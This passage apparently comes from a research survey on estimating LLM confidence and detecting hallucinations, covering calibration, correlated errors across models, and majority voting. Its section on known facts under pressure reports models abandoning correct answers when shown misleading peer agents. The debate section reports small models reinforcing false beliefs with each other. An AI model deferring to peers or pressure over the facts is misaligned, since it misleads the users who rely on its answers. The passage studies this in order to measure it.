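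The question about the mufti suggests why. In the text-only version, GPT-4.1 answered "2" and stated 100 percent confidence. It also gave 100 percent to seven of the nine rivals, including the correct answer, and 80 percent to the other two. The ratings added up to 9.56, and dividing by that total reduced the answer's score to 0.10. Normalising this way removes the overconfidence, but if a model gives nearly every candidate 100 percent, the score is roughly one divided by the number of candidates, whether the answer is right or wrong.

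Calibration and AUROC measure different things. In an invented example, two detectors score the same 100 answers, 40 of which are right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.40. Its calibration error is 0 because 40 percent of the answers are right, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this extreme case and recommends reporting both measures. The second detector gives every right answer 0.95 and every wrong one 0.85, so its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its calibration error is 0.53.

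Comparing the text-only DiNCo score with a constant score shows how little information it carried. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy never produces a Brier score above 0.25, though it requires knowing that accuracy. For GPT-4.1, text-only DiNCo scored 0.251 and self-consistency scored 0.252, so neither beat the constant. Self-consistency still ranked the answers far better than text-only DiNCo did, and its main fault was overconfidence. *DirEAG* (2026), which presents a method for estimating confidence in answers to mathematics problems, also includes a comparison with a constant. The method's AUROC was between 0.23 and 0.36 higher than the constant's 0.5, so its confidence did distinguish between individual problems.

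For detecting hallucinations, ranking is usually more important than calibration. A user who has checked a few hundred answers can learn that answers scored 0.9 are right only 60 percent of the time, and rescale the scores to match. But rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't put right answers above wrong ones if the scores don't already do so. On this evidence, self-consistency is the better choice for someone with text-only access to GPT-4.1 who needs to decide which answers to check. DiNCo's scores are closer to the model's real accuracy on average, which is useful for estimating how many answers in a batch are wrong but not for finding them.

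Stated numbers don't always fail this badly. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, replacing P(True) with a stated percentage lowered DiNCo's AUROC only from 0.879 to 0.857, although the rivals still came from beam search. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found the worst overconfidence where a model's accuracy was low and it stated high confidence even though its token probabilities were spread over several answers, a sign of uncertainty.

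A low ceiling on the scores can also improve calibration. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, normalise P(True) over rivals with a different formula:

score = exp(P(answer) / τ) / (sum of exp(P(candidate) / τ) over the answer and its rivals)

where τ is a constant chosen for each model. For Llama 3.2 3B, this reduced the calibration error of P(True) from 0.161 to 0.065. But with their τ of 0.7 and four rivals, the formula can't give any answer more than 0.51, even if P(True) is 1 for the answer and 0 for every rival. For a model that is often wrong, such a ceiling brings average confidence closer to accuracy whether or not the rivals reveal anything. Hedna and colleagues also chose their four models because normalised confidence was better calibrated than stated confidence for all of them, so the results don't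 show how often normalising helps.

### Known facts under pressure

Researchers can also test a model by pressing it to change its answer. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they showed it a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 percent. Perfect self-consistency therefore doesn't mean that a model will keep its answer when others contradict it.

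Xu and colleagues propose neighborhood consistency to predict which facts will survive. It combines how often the model answers the target question correctly with how often it answers m related questions correctly:

score = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m)^(1/m)

For example, if a model always answers the target correctly and gets three related questions right 100, 90 and 30 percent of the time, the score is 1 × (1 × 0.9 × 0.3)^(1/3) = 0.65. If it always gets one of the related questions wrong, the score is 0.

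In one case, a model always answered correctly that a certain railway in Waldo County, Maine, started in Belfast. When asked separately, it denied that Belfast is in Waldo County. A passage stating that Burnham Junction is in the county was then enough to make it change its answer to Burnham Junction.

The full test covered 2,000 facts that don't change over time, with about eight related questions each. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the questions, and other models filtered them, one using Google Search. At least two of three human experts had to approve each question. For each of four models, Xu and colleagues took the facts the model answered with perfect consistency and compared the 35 percent that had the highest neighborhood scores to the 35 percent that had the lowest. The table shows how much accuracy fell, in percent, when the prompt included misleading remarks from peers or misleading text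 attributed to a source.

| Model | Peers: low score | Peers: high score | Source: low score | Source: high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

Facts with high scores were more resistant in every comparison, but they were also easier and better known. Their median popularity was about 7 on a scale from 1 to 10, versus about 4 for low-scoring facts. Part of the difference in resistance may reflect how often each fact appears in the training text.

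Neighborhood consistency can't detect hallucinations, because computing it requires the correct answers to the target and all the related questions. The pressure tests also used only facts the models initially had right, so they don't show whether models give up false beliefs more easily than true ones. A false belief could have consistent neighbors too, for example if a model confuses two people and attributes one's entire career to the other.

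### Confidence after distraction

*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) adjusts a model's confidence in an answer based on how well the model resists pressure to change it. The method works on tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. The model first chooses a label and gives its confidence. The program then repeats the question with a distractor for each label the model didn't choose. A distractor may be a claim that Wikipedia gives another answer, a question about whether another answer could be right, or a misleading sentence inserted into the text.

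Two quantities summarise the reaction to k distractors:

μ = (sum of the model's confidence in each changed answer) / k

δ = |original confidence − average confidence after the distractors|

The raw reliability score is (1 − μ) / δ, with a tiny constant added to δ to avoid division by zero. Suppose a model chooses "contradiction" with 0.90 confidence. It changes to "neutral" at 0.80 after one distractor and keeps "contradiction" at 0.70 after the other. Then μ is 0.80 / 2 = 0.40, δ is |0.90 − 0.75| = 0.15, and the raw score is 4. If the model had kept its answer both times, at 0.86 and 0.88, μ would be 0, δ 0.03, and the raw score about 33. The program rescales the score to between 0 and 10, converts it into a factor between 0 and 1, and multiplies the original confidence by that factor.

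In counterfactual probing, a probe replaces the statement, and if the model's confidence hardly moves, it may not know the fact. Here the statement stays the same and a distractor is added as an argument against it, so the model is more likely to be right if its confidence hardly moves. Jawad and Caragea found that accuracy fell sharply as μ rose, and was often above 80 percent when μ was at most 0.2.

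In tests of six models on seven benchmarks, with 1,000 questions from each, CaliDist reportedly reduced average calibration error from 0.23 to 0.07. However, it fits its conversion curve for each task on 200 labelled examples, and labels alone can greatly improve calibration. On a set of paired tweets, Llama 3.1 8B started with an error of 0.135. Two standard adjustments, given the same 200 labels but no distractors, reduced it to 0.037 and 0.043. CaliDist reached 0.025 in that comparison, but the main results list 0.070 for what seems to be the same setting.

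The improvement in ranking is better evidence that distractors add information, since an ordinary rescaling of confidence doesn't change the order of the answers. CaliDist raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 on four benchmarks. The resulting scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, so many errors still ranked above correct answers.

As with DiNCo, the benefit depended on token probabilities. With them, GPT-4o mini's average calibration error over three benchmarks fell from 0.206 to between 0.028 and 0.041, depending on the type of distractor. With stated confidence, it went from 0.119 to between 0.109 and 0.122. Results for Gemini 2.0 Flash were similar. The formula may contribute to the weaker results with stated confidence. Stated confidences are often round numbers that repeat exactly, which makes δ zero and the raw score enormous. A model that abandoned its answer after both distractors but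 stated 90 percent each time would get a higher raw score than one that kept its answer and lowered its confidence from 90 to 87 percent.

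## When several models agree, how often are they all wrong?

A second model exposes an error only if it doesn't make the same one. If two models each accept one in ten false claims, the share that both accept could be anywhere from zero to one in ten, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana call this share false agreement and show what determines it in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026).

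### Two error rates and a correlation

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model wrongly accepts. Let ρ be the error correlation, which is zero if the models err independently and positive if they err together more often than that. Then:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The two square roots are the standard deviations of the models' errors, where accepting a false claim counts as 1 and rejecting it as 0.

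Suppose a target model accepts 10 percent of false claims and a verifier accepts 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent, of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the rate is 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.065, or about 2.5 percent, where 0.065 is the product of the standard deviations of their errors (0.300 and 0.218). The rate can't exceed 5 percent, because the verifier accepts only 5 percent of false claims.

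| Error correlation | False agreement | Share of the target's errors that the verifier exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 75% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 50% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, yet false agreement varies tenfold.

False agreement is the share of false claims that both models accept. The chance that an agreed claim is false also depends on how many claims are false to begin with. If two models judge 1,000 claims, with a false agreement of 2.5 percent, and both accept the same 90 percent of the true claims, the result varies with the number of false claims. With 200 false claims, the models agree on 5 false claims and 720 true ones, so 0.7 percent of the claims they agree on are false. With 800, they agree on 20 false claims and 180 true ones, so 10 percent are false. Gorbett and colleagues tested real models on three datasets and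 found that between 8 and 37 percent of the claims a typical pair accepted together were false, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes.

### The same wrong answer

The formula applies to true-or-false verdicts, where two wrong models necessarily agree. Questions with more possible answers leave room for two models to be wrong and still disagree. If one dates a bridge to 1932 and the other to 1929, comparing them still raises the alarm. Agreement conceals an error only if both models are wrong and their answers match:

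P(same wrong answer) = P(both wrong) × P(same answer, given that both are wrong)

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured the last factor on two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). One, HELM, had 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. The other, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since test writers include wrong options meant to look right. According to Gorbett and colleagues, the data imply that a pair of models gave the same wrong answer to 9.2 percent of all HELM questions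 and 17.7 percent of all Hugging Face questions.

Models that shared a developer, a base architecture or a similar size agreed more often when wrong. Accurate models did too, even when they had nothing obvious in common. For two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts 60 percent agreement on errors. It predicts 74 percent if both models are one standard deviation more accurate, while sharing a developer adds only 2 points. The two effects were closer on the Hugging Face data, at 5 points for accuracy and 7 for a shared developer. Models from different companies can still give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

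Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, the weaker models appeared more accurate than they were, because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

These leaderboards included models such as Llama 3.1 and 3.2, from 2024. If the link with accuracy persists, newer models will make fewer errors but have a larger fraction of them in common. In an invented example, two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and have an error correlation of 0.3, so they both accept 8.8 percent of false claims. Their successors each accept 5 percent, with a correlation of 0.6, and false agreement falls to 3.1 percent. However, comparing the two models exposes 56 percent of the target's errors in the older pair and only 38 percent in the newer pair.

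### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions in October 2026. The models ranged from Command R (August 2024) to GPT-5.4, GLM 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. That average may exaggerate the overlap, because a question that only one model missed counts as perfect agreement.

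A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5 percent. The vote still beat 11 of the models and was about ten points more accurate than their average, so Manrique and colleagues go too far when they conclude that voting doesn't help. They blame correlated errors for the shortfall, but the models' unequal strength probably explains part of it, because the vote gave Command R, which scored 57.7 percent, as much weight as Gemini.

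The results look better for someone who wants a warning instead of an answer. The vote was wrong on about 48 questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only five. On the other 43 or so, at least one model had the right answer and therefore disagreed with the majority. All 15 were right on 95 questions, so when they were unanimous they were wrong at most 5 times in 100. However, treating any disagreement as a warning would flag at least 205 questions, and the majority was right on most of those.

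The five questions that every model got wrong don't all reveal shared false beliefs. One depended on a government resolution that the models weren't given. Two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, which models tended to avoid. Manrique and colleagues describe one of the remaining two as ambiguous and the other as a matter of contested doctrine.

### Consistent answers to hard questions

On harder questions, agreement can be almost no evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The participants asked each question 50 times. One of the two question sets was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

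The full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of the GPQA tests, and 48 percent of those consistent answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong in 52 percent of all GPQA tests, so consistent answers were only slightly more likely to be right. GPT-4.1 mini was consistent in only 62 percent of tests, but 36 percent of its consistent answers were wrong. With a prompt to reason step by step, that error rate fell to 28 percent.

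Ding then checked whether models from another company repeated GPT-4.1's errors. Three Claude models answered 46 of the same questions, ten times each. The last column shows how often the wrong answers would match by chance, given how often each model chose each wrong letter.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
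| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The overlap is clear for Haiku and Sonnet, but for Opus it could be chance. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. Ding calls this check exploratory, and 46 questions are too few to give a reliable rate. The check does show that errors one model makes consistently can also appear in a competitor's model.

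Models favour some positions in a multiple-choice list, which complicates these results. Both GPT-4.1 models chose option D only about 15 percent of the time, wherever the correct answer was, so two models may agree on a letter partly because both avoid another one. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50 to 29 percent on a sample of 48 questions.

When nearly all models choose an answer marked wrong, the answer key may be at fault. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. All 37 models missed 160 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option, which the key marked wrong. In six of those cases, either the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. On most of the 160 questions, the models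 agreed much less, and Bradley considers most of the keys correct.

### Why a different model family barely helps

An obvious remedy is to use a verifier from another developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged the same fixed claims from five datasets. For this comparison, the researchers used verdicts from two kinds of probes, small classifiers they had trained to recognise true claims from a model's activations.

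| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both kinds of probe, pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated, but false agreement fell slightly with one kind and rose slightly with the other. This is partly because two families contributed only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs, so they raised the error rates of those pairs. Even without them, mixing families lowered false agreement only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with mass-mean probes and left it at 8.4 percent with logistic probes.

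The formula explains why the gain is so small. In the comparison without those two models, mass-mean probes wrongly accepted about 21 percent of false claims, and mixing families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.30. With both error rates at 0.21, the calculation is:

same family: 0.21² + 0.36 × 0.21 × 0.79 ≈ 10.4%

different families: 0.21² + 0.30 × 0.21 × 0.79 ≈ 9.4%

The chance overlap of 0.21², or 4.4 percent, remains however different the models are, and the correlation term shrinks by only a sixth. Lowering both error rates to 17 percent while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce false agreement further, to 8.0 percent. If a verifier from another family is slightly less accurate, its extra errors can therefore cancel out the benefit of its independence.

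Another comparison in the same study supports this. Replacing the models' yes-or-no answers with mass-mean probes cut false agreement from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers, so the drop came from the probes' greater accuracy. Even so, the less accurate of the two probes exposed only about 40 percent of the other's errors.

Individual pairs range from 0.5 to 29 percent around these averages, so it is better to measure a pair's shared errors than to infer them from the developers' names. The result also comes from probes judging ready-made claims, and Gorbett and colleagues did not test whether mixing families helps more when models write their own answers.

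Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose choosing models by how differently they write. They collected repeated answers by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs, as a zip program would. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. The researchers subtracted the space still saved after they shuffled the characters, which leaves the part due to patterns in the order of the text.

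Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks in the study, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and for differences in meaning. Five-model panels chosen using this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels. The gain is modest, but choosing the models doesn't require questions with known answers.

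### Adding more models

Correlation also limits what a larger panel can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation)

The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task close to the judge's in Finch-Zk. With an average correlation of 0.391, their nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

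On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, all nine models gave the same verdict 319 times, and 29 of those verdicts (9 percent) were wrong, meaning that they differed from the majority view of 100 people. If the models had erred independently, there would have been almost no unanimous errors. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. They still matter for a system like Finch-Zk, because when all nine models were wrong, about half of their verdicts were contradictions that most people had not found.

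Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations don't fully determine how often a larger group fails. The next table lists which of the models X, Y and Z get each question wrong on two invented four-question tests.

| Question | Wrong in test A | Wrong in test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | X, Y, Z |
| 2 | X, Y | X |
| 3 | X, Z | Y |
| 4 | Y, Z | Z |

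In both tests, each model misses two questions and each pair of models shares one miss, so every pairwise error correlation is zero. But the three models never all miss the same question in test A, while in test B they all miss a quarter of the questions. Comparing the models only in pairs wouldn't reveal this difference.

Real tests resemble test B when some questions defeat every model. Suppose that this is true of a share h of the questions, and that on the rest each model errs independently at rate e. The chance that all m models are wrong is then:

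P(all wrong) = h + (1 − h) × eᵐ

If h is 5 percent and e is 10 percent, two models are both wrong on 5.95 percent of questions, and five models are all wrong on 5.00 percent. Adding more models can't bring the rate below 5 percent.

In June 2026, Chen measured how often models all fail together, using 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2 percent. With so few joint failures, the exact rates are uncertain, and they may differ for the stronger models released since.

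On 79 multiple-choice GPQA questions, the models never all got the same question wrong. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all the models failed on the same 10 questions (12.7 percent). With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually guess the right letter, so multiple-choice tests can hide gaps in knowledge that all the models share. However, five language models graded the written answers, and they may have shared some errors too.

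### Choosing an answer and vouching for one

Agreement between models did much better in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Liu had Qwen3-235B write twelve candidate solutions to each problem and used several methods to choose among them. One took Qwen's own most common answer, and another had a model score the candidates. A third used a "jury" of DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen itself. Each solved the problem separately without seeing the candidates, and their most common answer decided the choice.

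The jury was the best of these methods on all seven benchmarks. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it answered 57 percent correctly, compared with 37 percent for Qwen's most common answer. No method could have done better, because Qwen's candidates included a right answer for only 57 percent of the problems. On GPQA, the jury led by 36 to 33 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

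Liu attributes the advantage of panels of different models to less correlated errors. The average error correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers by one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. In experiments that held panel size and accuracy fixed, panels of different models still beat one model sampled repeatedly, by 12 to 17 points on AIME 2024.

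This doesn't contradict the evidence of shared errors, because choosing an answer is easier than deciding whether to trust it. Suppose the four models answer a problem with 204, 204, 87 and 510. The right answer wins as long as it is more common than any single wrong one, so 204 may well be the best choice even though half the models disagree. Hallucination detection means deciding whether to trust 204, and the same four replies help much less with that.

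The number of possible answers matters too. Two models that pick wrong answers at random will match about once in a thousand problems on AIME, once in three on a four-option test, and every time on a true-or-false claim. Liu also reports how often the four models were unanimous and wrong:

| Benchmark | Form of answer | Unanimous and wrong, of all questions | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
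| AIME 2024 and 2025 | whole number | 0% | 100% |
| MATH-500 | mathematical expression | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA | four options | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | up to ten options | 14.3% | 70.2% |

On mathematics problems with open answers, a unanimous panel was very reliable. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, between a quarter and a third of unanimous answers were wrong. The 3.0 percent for GPQA is misleading on its own, because the figures imply that the panel agreed unanimously on only about 26 of the 198 questions and was wrong on six of those. Liu found that the models got these six wrong because they all applied the same textbook convention or rule of thumb where it didn't fit.

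The rates for GPQA and MMLU-Pro may be too pessimistic. The panel's most common answer was right on only 37 percent of GPQA questions, whereas the models in Chen's comparison, many of them small, averaged 66 percent. Something in Liu's setup may have lowered the models' accuracy. Liu also concedes that a vote may not beat the strongest member of a very uneven panel, as happened with Colombian law. Chen found that voting failed to beat the best member of most panels. Across all 455 possible panels of three models drawn from 15, voting on MMLU-Pro questions was on average ten points less accurate than the best of the three.

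Errors on ordinary factual questions can resemble those on either test. A made-up date or name is like a wrong AIME answer because another model is unlikely to invent the same one, as with the three unrelated expansions of "PGGB". A popular misconception is more like the GPQA errors, since it can lead every model to the same wrong answer. Agreement on an obscure detail is therefore better evidence than agreement on a well-known story, if the models answered independently.

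### Why the models must answer separately

Letting models discuss a claim before they vote can create agreement that reflects no additional knowledge. Suppose the verifier with the 5 percent error rate reads the target's verdict first and always adopts it. The verifier then makes all of the target's errors, so its error rate rises to 10 percent. False agreement is also 10 percent, twice the maximum for the same two models working separately.

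*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, October 2026) measured a milder form of this influence in eight small open models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model started with a stated confidence in a claim, read another agent's confidence, and then gave a new figure. The claims included true statements, open questions and popular falsehoods, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory.

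The models sometimes moved beyond both figures, or away from the other agent's view, rather than simply averaging the two. After an exchange, the two smallest Qwen models became more confident by about the same amount whether the claim was true or false, so the exchange wasn't helping them tell true claims from false ones.

Small shifts in confidence add up when agents keep talking. Dhayalkar had groups of twelve copies of the same model talk for eight rounds. Average confidence in false claims ended at 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.79 for Gemma 3 4B, but at 0.14 for Llama 3.1 8B. Simulations of 10,000 agents, based on the measured reactions, ended in confident belief in false claims for four of the eight models. The results depended heavily on the model and hardly at all on which agents talked to each other.

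Each group consisted of copies of a single small model, so the results don't show how a mixed group of large models would behave. But larger models can also defer to their peers, as Qwen3-30B did in the pressure tests by Xu and colleagues.

Finch-Zk avoids this kind of direct influence because the models that write its samples see neither the target's answer nor each other's. But several of them can still receive a reworded prompt containing the same mistake, and then their agreement isn't independent.

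## What can these tests show about factual truth?

When one model dates a bridge to 1931 and another to 1932, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement between models and a model's stable confidence can be strong or weak evidence that a statement is true, but neither can prove it.

### What a contradiction proves

If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Siding with the majority is reasonable but sometimes wrong. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three AI agents debated 1,754 questions and split two to one on 686 of them. The lone dissenter was right in 175 of those splits, or 25.5 percent. In the rest, either the majority was right or all three were wrong.

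A single model can contradict itself in the same way. GPT-4.1 gave confidence ratings above 0.5 to eight different claims about how many years a Tunisian mufti spent in office. At most one can be right, so if a rating above 0.5 counts as accepting a claim, the model accepted at least seven false ones. The ratings still don't prove that its original answer, 17 years, was false.

A model can reject two incompatible claims without making an error, because both may be false. For example, the mufti may have served neither 17 years nor 11. Exactly one claim must be true only if the two are complements, such as "17 years" and "not 17 years". A model that labels both of these false has made an error, but a model that has low confidence in both may just not know. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise methods that assume a model's support for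 a claim and for its negation must add up to 1. In 16 open models, they found an internal signal for "neither true nor false" that was distinct from the signals for true and for false. Low confidence in a negation therefore does not show that a model supports the original claim.

### How much agreement is worth

The strength of agreement as evidence depends on how often it occurs for true claims compared with false ones:

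ratio = share of true claims that both models accept / share of false claims that both accept

odds that an accepted claim is true = odds before the check × ratio

Suppose 80 percent of claims are true, so the odds that a given claim is true are 4 to 1. Two models agree in accepting 60 percent of the true claims, and each model accepts 30 percent of the false ones. The share of false claims that both accept depends on how much their errors overlap.

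| Overlap of errors | False claims both accept | Ratio | Share of jointly accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 9% | 6.7 | 3.6% |
| Error correlation of 0.3 | 15.3% | 3.9 | 6.0% |
| Complete | 30% | 2.0 | 11.1% |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.3, 6 percent of the accepted claims are false, but a user who assumes that the errors are independent would expect 3.6 percent.

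Much of this evidence comes from the first model alone. If that model accepts 75 percent of true claims, it accepts true claims 2.5 times as often as false ones (0.75 / 0.30), and 9.1 percent of the claims it accepts are false. Requiring the second model to agree lowers this share to 6 percent when the correlation is 0.3. But if the second model accepts all of the first one's errors, requiring agreement raises the share to 11.1 percent, because the second model still rejects a fifth of the true claims the first one accepted.

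The ratio also varies widely in real tests. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's consistent answers were wrong almost as often as its answers overall, so consistency had a ratio of only about 1.2. In the Colombian law test by Manrique and colleagues, at least 95 percent of the unanimous answers were right, compared with 84 percent of all majority answers, so unanimity had a ratio of at least 3.5.

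Agreement between answers can be much less reliable on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all matched. On three benchmarks, this happened for 55 to 59 percent of questions, and between 13.4 and 22.3 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong. On the much harder MedXpertQA, all eight answers still matched for 29 percent of questions, but 79 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. Anyone who treated unanimity as confirmation there would usually accept a wrong answer, though it could still be weak evidence for an answer if answers without unanimity were wrong even more often.

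Models can also agree with each other more than with the people whose judgement they are supposed to reproduce. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models and a group of human experts labelled 100 examples of what had gone wrong for students in mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of models scored 0.76 to 0.78, while individual models scored 0.52 to 0.60 against the human consensus. The task involves interpretation as well as fact, so the human labels are a less certain standard than the correct answer to a question about a date or a name.

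If 70 percent of true statements and 35 percent of false ones pass a counterfactual test of confidence, passing doubles the odds that a statement is true. This factor of 2 can be multiplied by the 3.9 from agreement only if the two signals are independent among true statements and among false ones. A popular misconception can produce both agreement and stable confidence, so the product would usually overstate the evidence.

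### A claim and its opposite

Gorbett and colleagues combine the two approaches by giving two models a claim and its complement, in separate requests. In one of their pairs, the first claim is that 61 is smaller than 72, and the second is that it is larger. Each model can respond to a pair in four ways:

| True claim | False claim | Result | What a checker sees without knowing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
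| accepts | rejects | correct | one claim accepted |
| rejects | accepts | flip | one claim accepted |
| accepts | accepts | double acceptance | a contradiction |
| rejects | rejects | no false claim accepted | both claims rejected |

A flip looks exactly like a correct response. A double acceptance proves an error, and if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because false agreement can't be lower:

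false agreement = P(both models accept both claims) + P(one accepts both, the other flips) + P(both flip)

The first term is the floor. In the researchers' example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10 percent. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, which gives a floor of 6 percent without an answer key. The other 4 shared errors involve at least one flip, so this method can't detect them.

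The upper bound on false agreement is the share of pairs where both models accept at least one claim in common. Suppose that in 80 of the other 90 pairs, both models accept only the true claim, and that in the last 10 they accept no claim in common. The upper bound is then 6 + 4 + 80 = 90 percent. A checker who sees only the verdicts can conclude that false agreement is between 6 and 90 percent.

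No calculation can narrow this range without further assumptions. Swapping the true and false labels of a pair turns two correct responses into two flips without changing either model's verdict, so both ends of the range are possible. Some statistical methods give a narrower estimate by assuming that models err independently once the truth is fixed, but shared misconceptions violate that assumption. Gorbett and colleagues used one such method to estimate a ceiling on false agreement, but on film reviews the real rate was above that ceiling for most pairs of models.

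The range was also wide in practice. For a typical pair of models, the upper bound was between 71 and 94 percent, depending on the dataset, while measured false agreement was between 2 and 33 percent. The lower bound is more useful. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, 8 to 37 percent of jointly accepted claims were false on three of the datasets, and the lower bound, which requires no labels, was 2 to 11 percent. In the worst case, 37 percent were false and the lower bound was 11 percent. On a fourth dataset, of simple statements about numbers, cities and translations, fewer than 3 percent were false. Every pair of claims in this test contained one false claim, so the figures would be lower for text that is mostly true.

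A model can have a low floor and still be wrong, because its wrong answers can be consistent. The floor revealed 71 to 98 percent of the models' false agreement before the correction for saying yes too often, and 30 to 78 percent after it. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, on both claims of each pair. On one dataset, the floor revealed only 5 percent of these probes' false agreement, and 73 percent came from both probes flipping. Training a model to avoid contradictions could likewise lower the floor without making the model more accurate.

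The method also needs well-formed complements. If a program writes two claims that are both true, a model that accepts both is right, but the test would count this as an error. Feng's counterfactual probes aren't usually complements, since "1944" and "1943" can both be wrong dates for an event. They can still show that a model accepts two conflicting claims, as long as the probe is incompatible with the original.

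### Misconceptions and outdated facts

Both kinds of test fail when models have learned the same myth. TruthfulQA, a 2022 question set, was designed around this problem. In an example from *DISCO* (2025), models asked which company makes the objectively best razor often answer "Gillette" instead of saying that there is no objective answer, probably because of advertising slogans in their training text. *CHORD* (2026) warns that on such questions the fluent, common answer may itself be the hallucination.

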